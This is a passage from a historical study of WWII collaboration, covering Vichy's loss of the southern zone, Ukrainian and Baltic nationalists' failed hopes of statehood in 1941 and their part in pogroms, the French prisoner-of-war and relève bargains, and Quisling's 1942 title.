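"Indifferent" is somewhat too strong, though. The German navy and Warlimont's colleagues wanted France as a military partner in 1940, and Hitler opened talks when he needed help in Africa and again over Iraq. He wanted French bases and supplies but had hardly any interest in a settlement with France. Böhme worked with the officers who favoured a settlement, so he had some reason to portray them as sensible men whom Hitler overruled, but the refusals he describes fit Paxton's findings.

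Paxton's evidence also weakens the claim that Vichy could only submit. In October 1940 Germany began expelling German Jews into France and stopped when Vichy protested furiously, but Vichy's protests over Lorraine that autumn failed. Vichy could therefore sometimes refuse, at least when Hitler did not care much, which makes it harder to excuse the antisemitic laws and military offers that Germany had not demanded.

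### The occupation of the southern zone

The armistice had left Vichy an unoccupied zone, a small army and the fleet. Vichy lost all three in November 1942. On 8 November American and British troops landed in Morocco and Algeria. French forces resisted them for up to three days, until Darlan, who happened to be in Algiers, agreed to a ceasefire. On 11 November German troops crossed the demarcation line and occupied southern France.

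Laval protested against the occupation and later called it the worst violation of the armistice. The Germans replied that France had violated it first, citing the clauses that forbade French forces to act against Germany and French citizens to fight for its enemies. Their claim had some basis, because French commanders in Africa were changing sides and Article 24 allowed Germany to end the armistice if France broke it. But the Vichy government had ordered its troops to resist the landings, and they did. Hitler had also had a plan for the occupation since December 1940, when Darlan and Huntziger were offering to fight for Africa.

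Laval stayed in office. He argued that if he had resigned, the whole country would have become a "vast maquis", an armed resistance, and thousands would have died. He said he had got the Germans to agree to leave alone the people from Alsace and Lorraine who had taken refuge in the south.

The Germans disarmed Vichy's small army. At dawn on 27 November they forced their way into the naval base at Toulon to seize the fleet they had solemnly declared they would not use, and the French crews sank their own ships. Germany then raised the occupation costs to 25 million Reichsmarks a day, or 500 million francs at 20 francs to the mark. This was 100 million francs a day more than France had paid before Darlan's bargain.

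## 1941: nationalists in the east who expected independence

In May 1941, the German army was training two battalions of Ukrainians for its coming attack on the Soviet Union. Ukrainian, Lithuanian, Latvian, Estonian and Belarusian nationalists hoped that a German victory would give them independent states. They could offer scouts, interpreters and armed men behind Soviet lines. None of them is known to have had a written German promise of independence.

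### Why they expected a state

Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia had been independent from 1918 until the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. The Soviet authorities nationalised property and arrested opponents, and in mid-June 1941 they deported more than 40,000 people from the three countries. Germany looked like the only power that could drive the Soviets out.

Ukrainians and Belarusians had only short-lived states after the First World War, and between the wars most of them lived under Soviet or Polish rule. Boshyk (1986) explains in *Ukraine during World War II* that such peoples felt no loyalty to the governments that ruled them and looked to any power that might redraw the existing borders.

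Imperial Germany had recognised Ukraine and Lithuania as states in 1918, when it wanted to weaken Russia. Hitler had since sponsored Slovakia and Croatia. In April 1941 the Ukrainian nationalists in Cracow sent Ante Pavelić a telegram congratulating him on his new Croatian state, according to *The OUN, the UPA and the Holocaust* (Rudling, 2011).

They also had a recent warning. On 15 March 1939 Ukrainian leaders declared Subcarpathia independent as Carpatho-Ukraine, but Hitler ignored them and let Hungary take the province. Peter Kleist, who dealt with Ukrainian questions in Ribbentrop's office, had argued against this. Kosyk's *The Third Reich and Ukraine* prints a record of what Kleist told a German journalist that week. According to Kleist, Hitler had called the decision tragic but inevitable, and had put aside a map of a greater Ukraine as only a dream for the time being. Kleist expected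 him to take up the Ukrainian cause again when it suited him, confident that the Ukrainians would come back because they depended on German help. Seven weeks later Andriy Melnyk, leader of the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN), wrote to Ribbentrop offering to help reorganise eastern Europe.

### The German offices that encouraged them

The OUN was a fascist movement that had used terrorism against Poland, and the Abwehr had given it money and training in return for information about Poland. The movement split in 1940, when most of the younger radicals followed Stepan Bandera (the OUN-B) and others stayed with Melnyk (the OUN-M). The Abwehr trusted Melnyk's people more, but in February 1941 it began working with Bandera's, who knew Soviet-ruled Ukraine better and could prepare an uprising there, according to the Center for Urban History's *OUN*.

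Kazys Škirpa, Lithuania's last envoy in Berlin, founded the Lithuanian Activist Front there in November 1940 and kept in touch with German intelligence while the Front's members organised cells in Lithuania. The Abwehr trained some Estonian refugees in Finland and a few dozen Belarusians.

In a memorandum of 2 April 1941, Alfred Rosenberg, soon to be minister for the occupied east, divided the Soviet Union into seven regions and proposed to weaken Russia permanently by building up its neighbours. Ukraine would have its own national life and might eventually become a state, either alone or in a federation with the Don and the Caucasus. He wanted Ukraine to keep Moscow in check and protect German living space.

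Hai-Nyzhnyk, in *The Ukrainian State*, treats Rosenberg's plan as a project for restoring Ukrainian statehood. Kosyk stresses that the regions would not be independent states and that Rosenberg wanted a Reichskommissar over each. Both descriptions fit, because Rosenberg planned for German rule first and statehood later, though supplying the German war effort took priority over both.

Lithuanian nationalists had even less to hope for from Rosenberg than Ukrainians did, because he planned to absorb the Baltic countries into the Reich. In May 1941 he drafted instructions for the region's future Reichskommissar, who was to make it a German protectorate and then part of the Reich. This meant Germanising the inhabitants Rosenberg thought racially suitable, bringing in German settlers and removing the people he did not want.

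### The battalions

In early 1941 Riko Yary of the OUN-B approached Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, head of the Abwehr, and Field Marshal Walther von Brauchitsch, commander-in-chief of the army. He wanted Ukrainian soldiers to swear loyalty to Ukraine and the OUN instead of to Hitler, and to transfer to the army of a Ukrainian state as soon as one existed. Kosyk reports that the officers more or less accepted these terms in March, but his account rests largely on what OUN members later said about the talks. By that account, the agreement was informal and kept secret from the Nazi Party and the government, and the officers warned the OUN that German policy might not turn out as the group hoped.

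The OUN-B recruited nearly 700 men. About 330 trained in Silesia as the Nachtigall battalion, in which Roman Shukhevych was the highest-ranking Ukrainian, and about 350 trained in Austria as the Roland battalion. The OUN-B saw them as the core of a national army, but in its instructions of 12 June the German army assigned them humbler work, such as disarming stray Soviet soldiers and guarding prisoners of war.

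### The proclamation in Lviv

German troops and Nachtigall entered Lviv, the main city of eastern Galicia, on 30 June 1941. Bandera's deputy, Yaroslav Stetsko, arrived the same day. That evening he read out a text to a hastily assembled meeting of 50 to 200 people, declaring that the OUN was creating a Ukrainian state that would work closely with "National-Socialist Greater Germany". Bandera, who was still in Cracow, appointed Stetsko by decree to head its government.

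The OUN-B proclaimed a Ukrainian state without asking Berlin for permission. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Proclamation of Ukrainian statehood, 1941* describes a plan to present Germany with an accomplished fact. The OUN-B reasoned that Germany would accept an ally if it behaved sensibly, and that otherwise the proclamation would give Ukrainians something to rally around.

Many people in Lviv believed Germany had already agreed to independence. They had seen Ukrainians in German uniform march in, a German officer had greeted the meeting, and the OUN-B controlled the city's radio for about three days. Andrei Sheptytsky, head of the Greek Catholic Church, gave the new government his blessing. But Professor Hans Koch, one of the two Abwehr officers present, later testified that he had told the meeting only Hitler could give orders in Ukraine.

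On 3 July Ernst Kundt, a senior official of the General Government, the German regime in central Poland, summoned Bandera and other Ukrainian leaders in Cracow. "We are not allies," he told them. He said the Germans were conquerors and only Hitler had the right to set up a government. Bandera answered that he had relied on a mandate from the Ukrainian people, not on German consent. His answer suggests that he had no German promise to cite, though he may have wanted to protect his friends in the Abwehr.

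The Germans arrested Bandera on 5 July and Stetsko on 9 July and took both to Berlin. Colonel Erwin Stolze of the Abwehr complained to Stetsko that the proclamation would cause German deaths, because Russian soldiers would now fight harder to hold their empire together. Stetsko replied that Germany's treatment of the Ukrainians would cause those deaths. The two leaders refused to revoke the proclamation, though most other Ukrainian groups in Lviv had assured the Germans of their loyalty.

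German security officials delayed a wider crackdown because they hoped for an uprising behind the Soviet lines west of Kyiv. They began mass arrests of OUN-B members only on 15 September, when German troops held most of Ukraine. The Germans imprisoned Bandera and Stetsko and later sent them to the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. The Center for Urban History dates their transfer to 1941 and Rudling dates Bandera's to October 1943, but they agree that the two men remained in German custody until the autumn of 1944.

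Melnyk tried a humbler approach. On 6 July he and several former officers asked Hitler for the honour of joining the "crusade" against Bolshevism in Ukrainian units, without mentioning independence. Hitler did not answer. He was not interested in Ukrainian soldiers even when they offered to serve without conditions, so the OUN-B's boldness cannot be the main reason the Ukrainians got no state.

### The Lithuanian provisional government

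The Lithuanians acted a week before the OUN-B and had a stronger claim, since their state had existed until the previous summer. When Germany invaded on 22 June, members of the Lithuanian Activist Front and many others rose against the retreating Soviet forces. By the usual estimate, at least 20,000 people took part and about 600 of them died. On the morning of 23 June Leonas Prapuolenis announced on Kaunas radio that Lithuania was independent again and had a provisional government under Škirpa. German troops reached the city the next day and found it largely under Lithuanian control.

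German officials kept Škirpa in Berlin under house arrest, so Juozas Ambrazevičius, a literary historian, led the cabinet in his place. The cabinet restored pre-war laws and local officials and drafted measures to return nationalised land and businesses. The Germans never recognised it and soon barred it from using newspapers and radio.

But the Germans did not arrest the Lithuanian ministers, though they had arrested Bandera. A note to Hitler of 5 July, which Kosyk summarises, partly explains why. Berlin had wanted only an advisory office in Lithuania, but German commanders were working with the government and relying on its partisans. Some of the partisans' officers were already looking forward to the end of the "German occupation".

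German officials pressed the ministers to become a council of advisers, and they declined. On 5 August Adrian von Renteln, the new German general commissioner for Lithuania, told them their work was over. The government had lasted six weeks, and its members recorded that it was ceasing work against its will. In September the Germans banned the Activist Front after it protested, and sent Prapuolenis to the Dachau concentration camp.

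### Hitler's conference of 16 July 1941

Hitler had settled the future of these countries three weeks before von Renteln dismissed the ministers. At his headquarters on 16 July, he gave Rosenberg, Göring and others the instructions about posing as liberators and concealing a permanent regime. According to Bormann's notes, the concealment would allow Germany to take "all necessary measures", including shooting and resettlement, while telling the inhabitants that it had come to provide order, food and transport. Germans were to speak of a task that the war had made necessary rather than of new Reich territory.

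He then divided up the land:

- The whole Baltic area would become Reich territory.
- Galicia would become Reich territory too, as it had once belonged to Austria.
- Germany would empty the Crimea of its inhabitants, settle it with Germans and annex as much land to the north of it as possible.
- The German settlements on the Volga and the oil district of Baku would also go to the Reich.
- Finland could have the area around Leningrad after Germany had razed the city. Germany should cautiously prepare to annex Finland itself as a federated state.

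Hitler said Germany's task was to cut up the "giant cake" of conquered Soviet territory in order to dominate, administer and exploit it. He welcomed the Soviet call for partisan warfare because it would let Germany exterminate anyone who opposed it. He also warned against making German rule depend on particular individuals, and held up British dealings with the Indian princes as an example. This system had no place for nationalist leaders such as Bandera and Škirpa, however loyal they were.

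Rosenberg objected to annexing the land north of the Crimea because Ukrainians lived there, and Bormann remarked in the record that Rosenberg seemed to have a "soft spot" for them. According to PHDN's Nuremberg transcript, the prosecutor pointed out that Rosenberg objected to nothing else in the programme. He had no reason to object to annexing the Baltic countries, which he had proposed himself. Göring said that for the present only food, the economy and safe roads mattered.

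Bormann disliked Rosenberg and may have sharpened the exchange in his record of it, but Germany's next actions agree with that record. On 1 August it attached eastern Galicia, where Ukrainian nationalism was strongest, to the General Government, under the same governor as Cracow and Warsaw. Hitler put Erich Koch, one of the party's harshest regional leaders, in charge of most of the rest of Ukraine, and let Romania have Odessa and the surrounding area. Galician Ukrainians kept some schools, cooperatives and a welfare committee, and lived under a less brutal regime than Koch's, but Germany had cut them off from the rest of the country they had hoped to unite.

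The Roland battalion was still on its way to the front. On 9 August an Abwehr officer telegraphed that, after consultation with Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied eastern territories, the battalion must leave the campaign "for political reasons". In Romania, German troops trained machine guns on the men and disarmed them.

### What the Baltic self-administrations could decide

Germany combined Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and part of Belarus into one territory, Ostland, under the Reichskommissar Hinrich Lohse. Nationalists in Latvia and Estonia had fared no better than those in Kaunas. Latvians tried to organise a central authority in Riga in July, but the Germans did not recognise them. The Germans also rejected a request for an independent Estonia from Jüri Uluots, the country's last lawful prime minister.

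The Germans still needed people to run the three countries. In Estonia they appointed Hjalmar Mäe, a politician from the pre-war far right, to head a directorate. General Oskars Dankers led a similar body in Latvia, and General Petras Kubiliūnas led a group of "general counsellors" in Lithuania that included a few former ministers of the provisional government. In March 1942 Rosenberg issued a decree formalizing these self-administrations.

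They ran schools, local courts, health care, roads and much of the police, and used their own languages and many of their pre-war laws. This was useful to people who had just lived through a year of Soviet rule. But they worked under German general commissioners, who could give them orders and replace their members. They had no say over foreign policy, the SS or the main industries. They could not return most of the farms and firms that the Soviet authorities had seized, because Germany treated these as its booty. They also had to help collect food and find workers for Germany.

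Belarusian nationalists got less than their Baltic counterparts. Wilhelm Kube, the general commissioner in Minsk, allowed them a welfare organisation in October 1941 and encouraged Belarusian schools, but they had no body comparable to the Baltic directorates.

Germany had picked these men partly because none of them could claim to lead a government. Kubiliūnas owed his post to the Germans, unlike Ambrazevičius's cabinet, which had spoken for an independent Lithuania. Like the VNV's posts in Belgium, the self-administrations gave local people some influence over daily life without committing Germany to anything about the country's future.

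### The murder of the Jews

Many of the nationalists wanted states without Jews, and they began attacking Jews at once. According to Rudling, Stetsko wrote to Bandera on 25 June 1941 that the OUN-B was forming a militia that would "help remove the Jews". On the day of the proclamation, OUN-B posters in Lviv named Jews among the enemies people should destroy. EHRI, a European network of Holocaust archives, judges that the OUN-B played a key role in the pogroms of western Ukraine.

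Before leaving Lviv, the Soviet authorities murdered between 2,000 and 3,000 prisoners. The Germans had the new Ukrainian militia seize Jews and force them to carry out the corpses, while German soldiers and OUN-B activists publicly blamed the Jews for the killings. On 1 July crowds of Ukrainians and Poles joined the militia and the Germans in beating, raping and murdering Jews across the city. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Lwów Pogrom of July 1, 1941* puts the death toll at several hundred at least and perhaps a few thousand. It describes the common figure of 4,000 as too high, probably because that figure includes people the Germans shot later that month.

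Historians differ over who was most to blame for the pogroms. Himka, in *The Lviv Pogrom of 1941*, argues that the Germans created the conditions for the pogrom and encouraged it. Rudling puts more weight on the OUN-B's own plans, and counts at least 58 pogroms in western Ukrainian towns, with 13,000 to 35,000 victims. The two views are compatible, since the Germans wanted violence and the OUN-B had prepared men to commit it.

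In late June, Franz Walter Stahlecker, the SS commander for the region, used a band led by the journalist Algirdas Klimaitis to start a pogrom in Kaunas. He later reported that about 3,800 Jews had died and that his men had hidden the German role. Klimaitis did not answer to the provisional government. The ministers disapproved of public killings but did nothing effective to stop the murders. They approved a camp for Jews in Kaunas and a battalion whose members soon began shooting Jews there. On 1 August they adopted rules requiring Jews to wear a yellow badge and live in separate districts.

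The shootings then spread across Lithuania. By December the SS unit that covered most of the country had recorded more than 130,000 victims, nearly all of them Jews, and Lithuanian auxiliaries had done much of the killing. In Latvia a commando under Viktors Arājs killed at least 26,000 people, most of them Jews. German and Estonian police murdered almost all of the roughly 1,000 Jews who had remained in Estonia.

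In *Memorandum from Rosenberg file, 7 May 1941*, Rosenberg (1941) counted on local help, planning camps and forced labour for Jews whom the Ukrainians had not already driven out. The nationalists had their own reasons for this violence. They blamed Jews for Soviet rule, and before the invasion began, the OUN-B had urged its followers to attack them.

### Promises and hopes

No one has been able to produce a German promise of independence, but the OUN-B felt deceived. It replied to the German demand that it dissolve Stetsko's government in a memorandum of 14 August, which appears in Neodemocracy's *Memorandum of the OUN (Bandera) on the terms of cooperation* (2022). In it, the movement argued that it had cooperated with Germany from the beginning because it believed Germany would foster an independent Ukraine. German officers had encouraged that hope for years by paying and training people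 whose only aim was a state.

The German army came closer to breaching its agreement about the battalions. If the OUN's account of that agreement is accurate, the army accepted that Ukrainian soldiers would one day serve a Ukrainian state, then disarmed them when their leaders proclaimed one. But the officers had no power to create such a state and had warned that Berlin might want something else. The Flemish Legion had a much stronger grievance that summer because an SS officer had signed definite terms.

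A defender of the nationalists could argue that they acted first because they knew they had no promise of independence. Acting first would have worked only if removing their governments had caused Germany more trouble than it would accept. That might have been true for a few weeks, when the army needed quiet roads and local help, and officials in Berlin waited before making mass arrests. As the front moved east, removing the governments became less trouble for Germany.

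Meanwhile, the German army deliberately avoided correcting false hopes. On 7 July the Seventeenth Army, operating in Galicia, ordered its officers to prevent the creation of a Ukrainian state or army, but not to express any opinion on the subject to Ukrainians.

By the autumn these movements had given Germany intelligence before the invasion, a rising in Lithuania that hampered the Soviet retreat, officials to run towns and villages, and men to help murder the Jews. Even after Germany dismissed the movements' leaders, Shukhevych and many others from the disbanded battalions went on serving in German uniform until 1943.

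In March 1944, when the OUN-B was again negotiating with the SS, its representative Ivan Hrynokh said that in 1941 Ukraine would have been satisfied with its own administration under a German protectorate. He had reason to make the old demands sound modest because he was trying to win back German support, but Hitler had not been prepared to grant even a protectorate.

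## French prisoners of war and the 1942 exchange of workers for prisoners

About 1.55 million French soldiers went to Germany as prisoners after the defeat of 1940, and close to a million of them were still there in 1945, according to Scheck's *The Prisoners of War and the German Women*. Getting these men back mattered to French families more than almost anything else. Hitler could release them a few thousand at a time and keep the rest for the next negotiation, whereas he would not give the Lithuanians or Ukrainians a state because he wanted their land.

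### The hold the armistice gave Germany

The armistice required France to release all its German prisoners but let Germany keep its French prisoners until a peace treaty, which never came. When two countries hold each other's soldiers, the threat of retaliation gives each a reason to treat its captives decently, and France gave up that protection by signing the armistice.

Scheck argues that collaboration replaced the threat of retaliation as protection for French prisoners. Serious mistreatment of them would have endangered Vichy's cooperation, so Germany had a reason to observe much of the Geneva Convention, the treaty on prisoners of war. This helps explain why most French prisoners were guarded fairly loosely. It also implies that Vichy could not stop cooperating without putting them at risk.

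Germany also needed the prisoners as workers, and each healthy man Hitler released left a German employer one worker short. By the end of 1940, 95 per cent of the prisoners were working in the German economy, and on many farms a Frenchman did the work of a farmer who had gone to the army.

### Scapini and the agreement of November 1940

In August 1940 Pétain made Georges Scapini his special ambassador for prisoners of war. Scapini was a right-wing veteran who had lost his sight in battle in 1915. He spoke German well, had met Hitler twice before the war and knew Abetz from a Franco-German friendship group.

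Under the Geneva Convention, a protecting power, normally a neutral country, inspected the camps and passed on prisoners' complaints. The United States did this for the French until November 1940, when Hitler, angry at American support for Britain, demanded that Vichy take over. This would make Vichy responsible for protecting French prisoners from the army that had defeated France. Vichy accepted in an agreement of 16 November, three weeks after Montoire. Its officials thought refusing would be risky, and they hoped direct access to the prisoners would help win them over to Pétain's policies. Hitler had also indicated that he would reward Vichy, among other things by releasing fathers and eldest brothers from poor families with four children.

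Scapini opened an office in Berlin and sent inspectors to the camps and work detachments. He got on well with General Hermann Reinecke, who was in charge of prisoners at the German high command. The French had lost a neutral protector, but Scheck thinks Scapini was probably right to say after the war that there had been no real alternative. Belgian prisoners kept the services of the American embassy until the United States entered the war in December 1941, and Germany then refused to accept another neutral country in its place. Scheck doubts that the Belgians had fared any better than the French.

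The major rewards Vichy expected did not follow. A minister's reply to Bouvard's written question in the French parliament, *Deportes internes et resistants*, dates the official notices about the release of fathers to June 1941, seven months after the agreement. In May 1941, during the talks that led to the Paris Protocols, Vichy announced that about 100,000 veterans of the First World War would come home, according to a London report in Papers Past, *Nazi Concessions*. Only 53,000 did, by the official count in Touzet (1977), *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires sociales*, a French Senate report on benefits for former prisoners. The announcement came from Vichy, so the shortfall does not prove that Germany broke an undertaking. Vichy may have overestimated how many such men were in the camps.

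In *Les prisonniers de guerre français au Stalag VIII C (1940-1945)*, a study of one large camp in Silesia, Blaizot (2019) credits the Protocols with the release of 200,000 prisoners. This figure is much too high. According to Touzet, 193,000 men came home from Germany in all of 1941, and Germany sent back 86,500 of them under the Geneva Convention because they were medical staff, sick or unfit.

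### General Giraud's escape

In April 1942 General Henri Giraud escaped from German captivity. Hitler was furious and suspended all the agreements that benefited French prisoners, as well as some of their rights under the Geneva Convention, including camp inspections and the repatriation of the sick. Scapini begged Giraud to go back and offered himself to Hitler as a hostage until Giraud returned, but Hitler refused.

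This was a breach, since Hitler withdrew what Germany had agreed to and punished more than a million men for one general's escape. But Reinecke and other officials ignored or weakened many of his orders, and the inspections resumed after a few months. In March 1943 Reinecke told Scapini in confidence that he had quietly cancelled the last of the orders. Vichy could not force Hitler to restore the prisoners' rights, and they got them back because German officers found it sensible.

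### Laval's bargain with Sauckel

In March 1942 Hitler put Fritz Sauckel, a regional Nazi Party leader, in charge of finding workers for the German war economy. On 5 May Sauckel authorised the use of force to recruit them in all the occupied countries. Berger (2003), in *L’exploitation de la main d’œuvre française dans l’industrie sidérurgique allemande*, explains Laval's response as an attempt to spare France forced recruitment.

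Sauckel came to Paris in June wanting 150,000 skilled workers. According to the French prosecutors at Nuremberg, Abetz presided over the talks, and the French ministers were reluctant to introduce forced labour (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for IMT*, 1946). The two sides settled on the relève, named after the relief of one soldier by another. French volunteers would work in Germany, and Germany would release prisoners in exchange.

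Laval announced the scheme on the radio on 22 June and said in the same speech that he wanted Germany to win the war. Three days later in London, The Spectator's *Laval's New Bargain* (1942) pointed out that by Laval's own wording the volunteers had to leave first, and that he had not promised one prisoner for each worker. France would have to deliver before Germany did, as it had over Syria a year earlier.

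Accounts of the terms give different numbers. The French national labour archives, in Archives nationales du monde du travail's *Travailler en temps de guerre* (2025), describe an exchange of three workers for one prisoner. The Paris liberation museum, in Musée de la Libération's *Affiche « La relève continue »*, gives the bargain as 250,000 workers for 50,000 prisoners, which is five for one. Blaizot reports both rates, three as the promise and five as the practice. The figures fit together if the 150,000 specialists were part of the 250,000:

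- counting only the specialists, 150,000 ÷ 50,000 = 3 workers for each prisoner;
- counting everyone, 250,000 ÷ 50,000 = 5 workers for each prisoner.

*French War Prisoners* (1942), an August report in New Zealand's Nelson Evening Mail, supports this reading. It includes an appeal that ties the release of 50,000 prisoners to the departure of the specialists, whose number the paper printed as 1,500,000, almost certainly a misprint for 150,000. Laval's claim of three workers for one prisoner was therefore technically true, but a volunteer without a trade would not have secured any prisoner's release.

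The appeal also put the number of prisoners still in Germany at 1.2 million. Freeing them all would have taken 3.6 million workers at three for one, or about one in eleven of the French population, and six million at five for one. Under the terms Laval agreed to, the relève would bring back about one prisoner in 24, so most families hoping for the return of a husband or son were bound to be disappointed.

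French workers had another reason to be wary. Some had already volunteered to work in Germany on temporary contracts. On 20 May 1942, a month before Laval's speech asking for more volunteers, Germany broke its word and extended all these contracts indefinitely, so the workers could no longer leave when the agreed period ended.

### From volunteers to compulsory labour

The first train of freed prisoners arrived in France on 11 August 1942, and Vichy held a public celebration to encourage more men to volunteer to work in Germany. Only about 70,000 people volunteered, according to the Musée de la Libération.

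On 26 August Dr Michel, a senior administrator on the German military staff in France, wrote to the French official responsible for economic relations with Germany. He said Laval had promised to make every effort to send 350,000 workers, of whom 150,000 should be metalworkers. Michel did not explain why his total was higher than 250,000 or mention a number of prisoners. He added that volunteers would clearly not be enough, so the French government must now issue decrees to register idle workers, stop people from changing jobs without permission and conscript labour for Germany.

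Vichy passed such a law nine days later, on 4 September. Men between 18 and 50 who worked less than 30 hours a week had to report to their town hall, and the state could direct workers to jobs it considered necessary. Berger calls this the "forced relève". Prisoners continued to come home, but the workers sent to Germany in exchange no longer had a choice. Berger reports that nearly half of all French workers deported to Germany left under this law, before the better-known STO existed.

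Sauckel told Hitler that he had completed his first French programme by the end of December. By then, according to Touzet's figures, Germany had released 24,150 prisoners under the relève, about half the number agreed.

In January 1943 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, passed on Hitler's decision that Germany no longer needed to show the French particular consideration. On 11 January Sauckel announced in Paris that he wanted another 250,000 workers by mid-March, 150,000 of them skilled. German factories needed them to replace key workers whom the army was calling up for the front.

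Vichy introduced the STO, its compulsory labour service, on 16 February. The law conscripted young men by year of birth, whatever their trade, starting with those born between 1920 and 1922. The Germans had argued that it was unfair for the working class to carry the burden alone. On the day the law appeared, Sauckel told colleagues in Berlin that he had persuaded Laval after difficult discussions.

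Sauckel made new demands almost at once. In April he asked for 120,000 workers in May and 100,000 in June. In June he decided to take 500,000 more by the end of the year, and to put another million people to work in France on German orders. He complained to Hitler that Pétain was still the chief obstacle to conscripting French women, so Vichy was resisting on at least one point.

Letters produced by the prosecutors at Nuremberg show that Vichy was under heavy pressure, but its own officials drew up the lists. The prosecutors, who were trying to convict Sauckel, described Vichy as a "pseudo-government" on which he had imposed these laws. According to the thesis *La France et les Français devant le service du travail obligatoire (1942-1945)*, Vichy's laws forced 600,000 to 650,000 people to leave for Germany between September 1942 and the summer of 1944, and France was the only occupied country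 to supply all the men Germany asked for, at least until the summer of 1943.

At first, many French people seemed to care less about avoiding the labour draft than about making sure it fell equally on everyone. Large-scale disobedience came later. Some men took protected jobs or obtained false medical certificates. Others went into hiding, and some of them joined the maquis. Laval had accepted the relève to avoid compulsion, but less than a year later he was running a system of forced labour that discredited his government and helped the Resistance grow.

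### Prisoners into "free workers"

In April 1943 Sauckel arranged in Paris for French prisoners to become civilian workers without leaving Germany. According to Blaizot, Scapini had thought of the idea in 1941. The Germans called the men "free workers" and presented the change as a favour. In principle a prisoner had to volunteer and sign a labour contract.

Converted prisoners no longer had guards and could move around a little more. Berger adds that they earned much more, while their families went on receiving their army allowance. The scheme also offered two weeks' leave in France, but each group could go only after the previous one had come back. In April, 43 of the first 1,000 men on leave stayed in France, and by August 2,000 out of 8,000 had done so. The authorities then stopped granting leave. Ninety-nine men from the camp Blaizot studied were among those who disappeared that August,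 and the Germans had still not found them a year later.

In exchange for the nominal status of free worker, the prisoner gave up the protection of the Geneva Convention. He lost his right to parcels from the International Red Cross and to diplomatic protection, and Germany could now employ him in an arms factory without directly violating the convention. The prosecutors at Nuremberg insisted that his work, lodging and rations stayed the same. They had an interest in denying that he had gained anything, but nobody disputes that he still could not go home.

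The prosecutors also claimed that the great majority of prisoners refused to take part. Most did remain prisoners, but by June 1944 Germany had converted 221,443 of them, nearly one in four, according to CEHM (2025), a history site in the French town of Saint-Apollinaire. The Germans often converted whole work detachments at once. In Blaizot's camp, a French officer and a member of Scapini's mission joined a German officer in September 1943 to promote the scheme, promising better food and clothes and the same rights as German workers. Some men volunteered. Others went along because they feared being transferred to another detachment or camp. The prisoners came to detest the French officer for his part in the campaign.

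### Who came home before 1945

The count in Touzet's report covers prisoners whom Germany sent home from its own territory. It does not include converted prisoners, who stayed there.

| Reason for release | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick or unfit, and medical staff | 30,000 | 86,500 | 38,600 | 13,350 | 14,100 | 182,550 |
| From Alsace and Lorraine | 60,000 | – | – | – | – | 60,000 |
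| First World War veterans | – | 52,000 | 1,000 | – | – | 53,000 |
| "Humanitarian" cases | – | 30,000 | 3,000 | – | – | 33,000 |
| Relève | – | – | 24,150 | 74,200 | 1,300 | 99,650 |
| Specialists, railwaymen, civilians and others | – | 24,500 | 8,250 | 3,450 | 10,600 | 46,800 |
| **All** | **90,000** | **193,000** | **75,000** | **91,000** | **26,000** | **475,000** |

Another 62,000 men left German camps in France, where Germany held most of the soldiers from the French colonies. About 71,000 prisoners escaped, and 21,000 died.

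By the official count, 475,000 French prisoners returned during the war, 99,650 of them (21 per cent) under the relève. The share was higher from 1942 to 1944, when the relève accounted for 52 per cent of the 192,000 men Germany sent home. Scheck writes in a footnote, without giving figures, that most of the prisoners who returned during the war benefited from the relève, which fits these later years but not the war as a whole. The relève also accounted for a minority of early releases in Blaizot's sample of 1,022 prisoners from one camp. Germany released 369 of them early, and the relève was the second most common reason, after illness or wounds.

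Many of the prisoners Germany chose to release under the relève were old or sick and of little use to it as workers. This may partly explain why the number of sick prisoners going home under the Geneva Convention fell sharply as the relève grew, although Hitler's suspension of 1942 must also have contributed. In August 1942, German doctors at Blaizot's camp decided that nearly half of the unfit men they examined could go back to work.

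Germany released 240,500 of the 475,000 prisoners who came home only on "captivity leave", so they were still legally prisoners. In 1943 it gave a final release to just 16,000 men across all categories, so at least 58,000 of that year's 74,200 relève prisoners must have returned on leave.

The relève was a harsh bargain, but Germany largely kept to it. Germany had offered 50,000 prisoners for the first 250,000 workers. If the same rate applied to the other 250,000 workers Sauckel demanded in January 1943, it would have owed 100,000 prisoners in all, and it eventually released almost that many. The prisoners came home later than the workers left, but the terms had allowed for that. Laval had also hoped to avoid compulsion, but Sauckel is not known to have promised that volunteers would be enough, and his order of 5 May had already given him the power to use force.

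Vichy still obtained little compared with what it supplied. It sent at least six conscripted workers for every prisoner who came back under the relève. About 232,000 prisoners, roughly one in seven of those Germany had registered, returned because of Vichy's negotiations. This figure excludes the sick, whom Germany returned under the Geneva Convention, and the men from Alsace and Lorraine, whom it freed because it regarded them as Germans. The Allied armies freed 910,000 prisoners in 1945.

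## Quisling and Mussert from 1942: titles without power

In 1942 Germany gave titles to the leaders of two fascist parties. Vidkun Quisling became minister-president of Norway in February, and Anton Mussert became "Leader of the Dutch People" in December. They had less to bargain with than Laval, who ran an administration Germany relied on and was trading workers for prisoners in the summer of 1942. Quisling and Mussert had few followers and little that Germany could not take for itself. Each hoped his title would lead to a real government and, in time, an independent state.

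### The ceremony at Akershus

Since September 1940 Terboven had ruled Norway through ministers he appointed, with Quisling outside the cabinet. On 30 January 1942 these ministers resigned and asked Quisling to form a "national government". Terboven marked the change on 1 February with a ceremony at Akershus castle in Oslo. Quisling took the title of minister-president and claimed the powers that the constitution gave to the king and the Storting. He held his cabinet meetings in the Royal Palace.

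But under the agreement behind the ceremony, Terboven was to transfer to Quisling only parts of the responsibility for civil administration, according to the Norwegian Government's *Illegal Vidkun Quisling government in Oslo 1942-1945*. On 11 February General Nikolaus von Falkenhorst, the German army commander in Norway, drafted a notice stating that executive power remained with the Reichskommissar. Mispelkamp (1985), in *The Kriegsmarine, Quisling and Terboven*, quotes this notice as a fair measure of what had changed.

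Most of the ministers stayed, but the three who did not belong to Quisling's party left, and he gave finance, trade and food supply to party members. Quisling wanted a peace treaty and an army, but according to the Norwegian Government, Oslo had no foreign or defence ministry from September 1940 until the end of the war. A few foreign-service officials worked in the interior ministry, which also handled the remaining defence business.

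### A treaty by 1 May

Germany and Norway were still formally at war, so prize law, the rules on capturing enemy ships, allowed Germany to seize Norwegian merchant ships even if they came home voluntarily. Quisling objected in January 1942, and Admiral Raeder took the matter to Hitler. Hitler sided with them on 22 January and decided that Germany would from then on seize only ships that worked for the Allies or carried cargo for them. The concession was useful but did not reduce Hitler's control over Norway.

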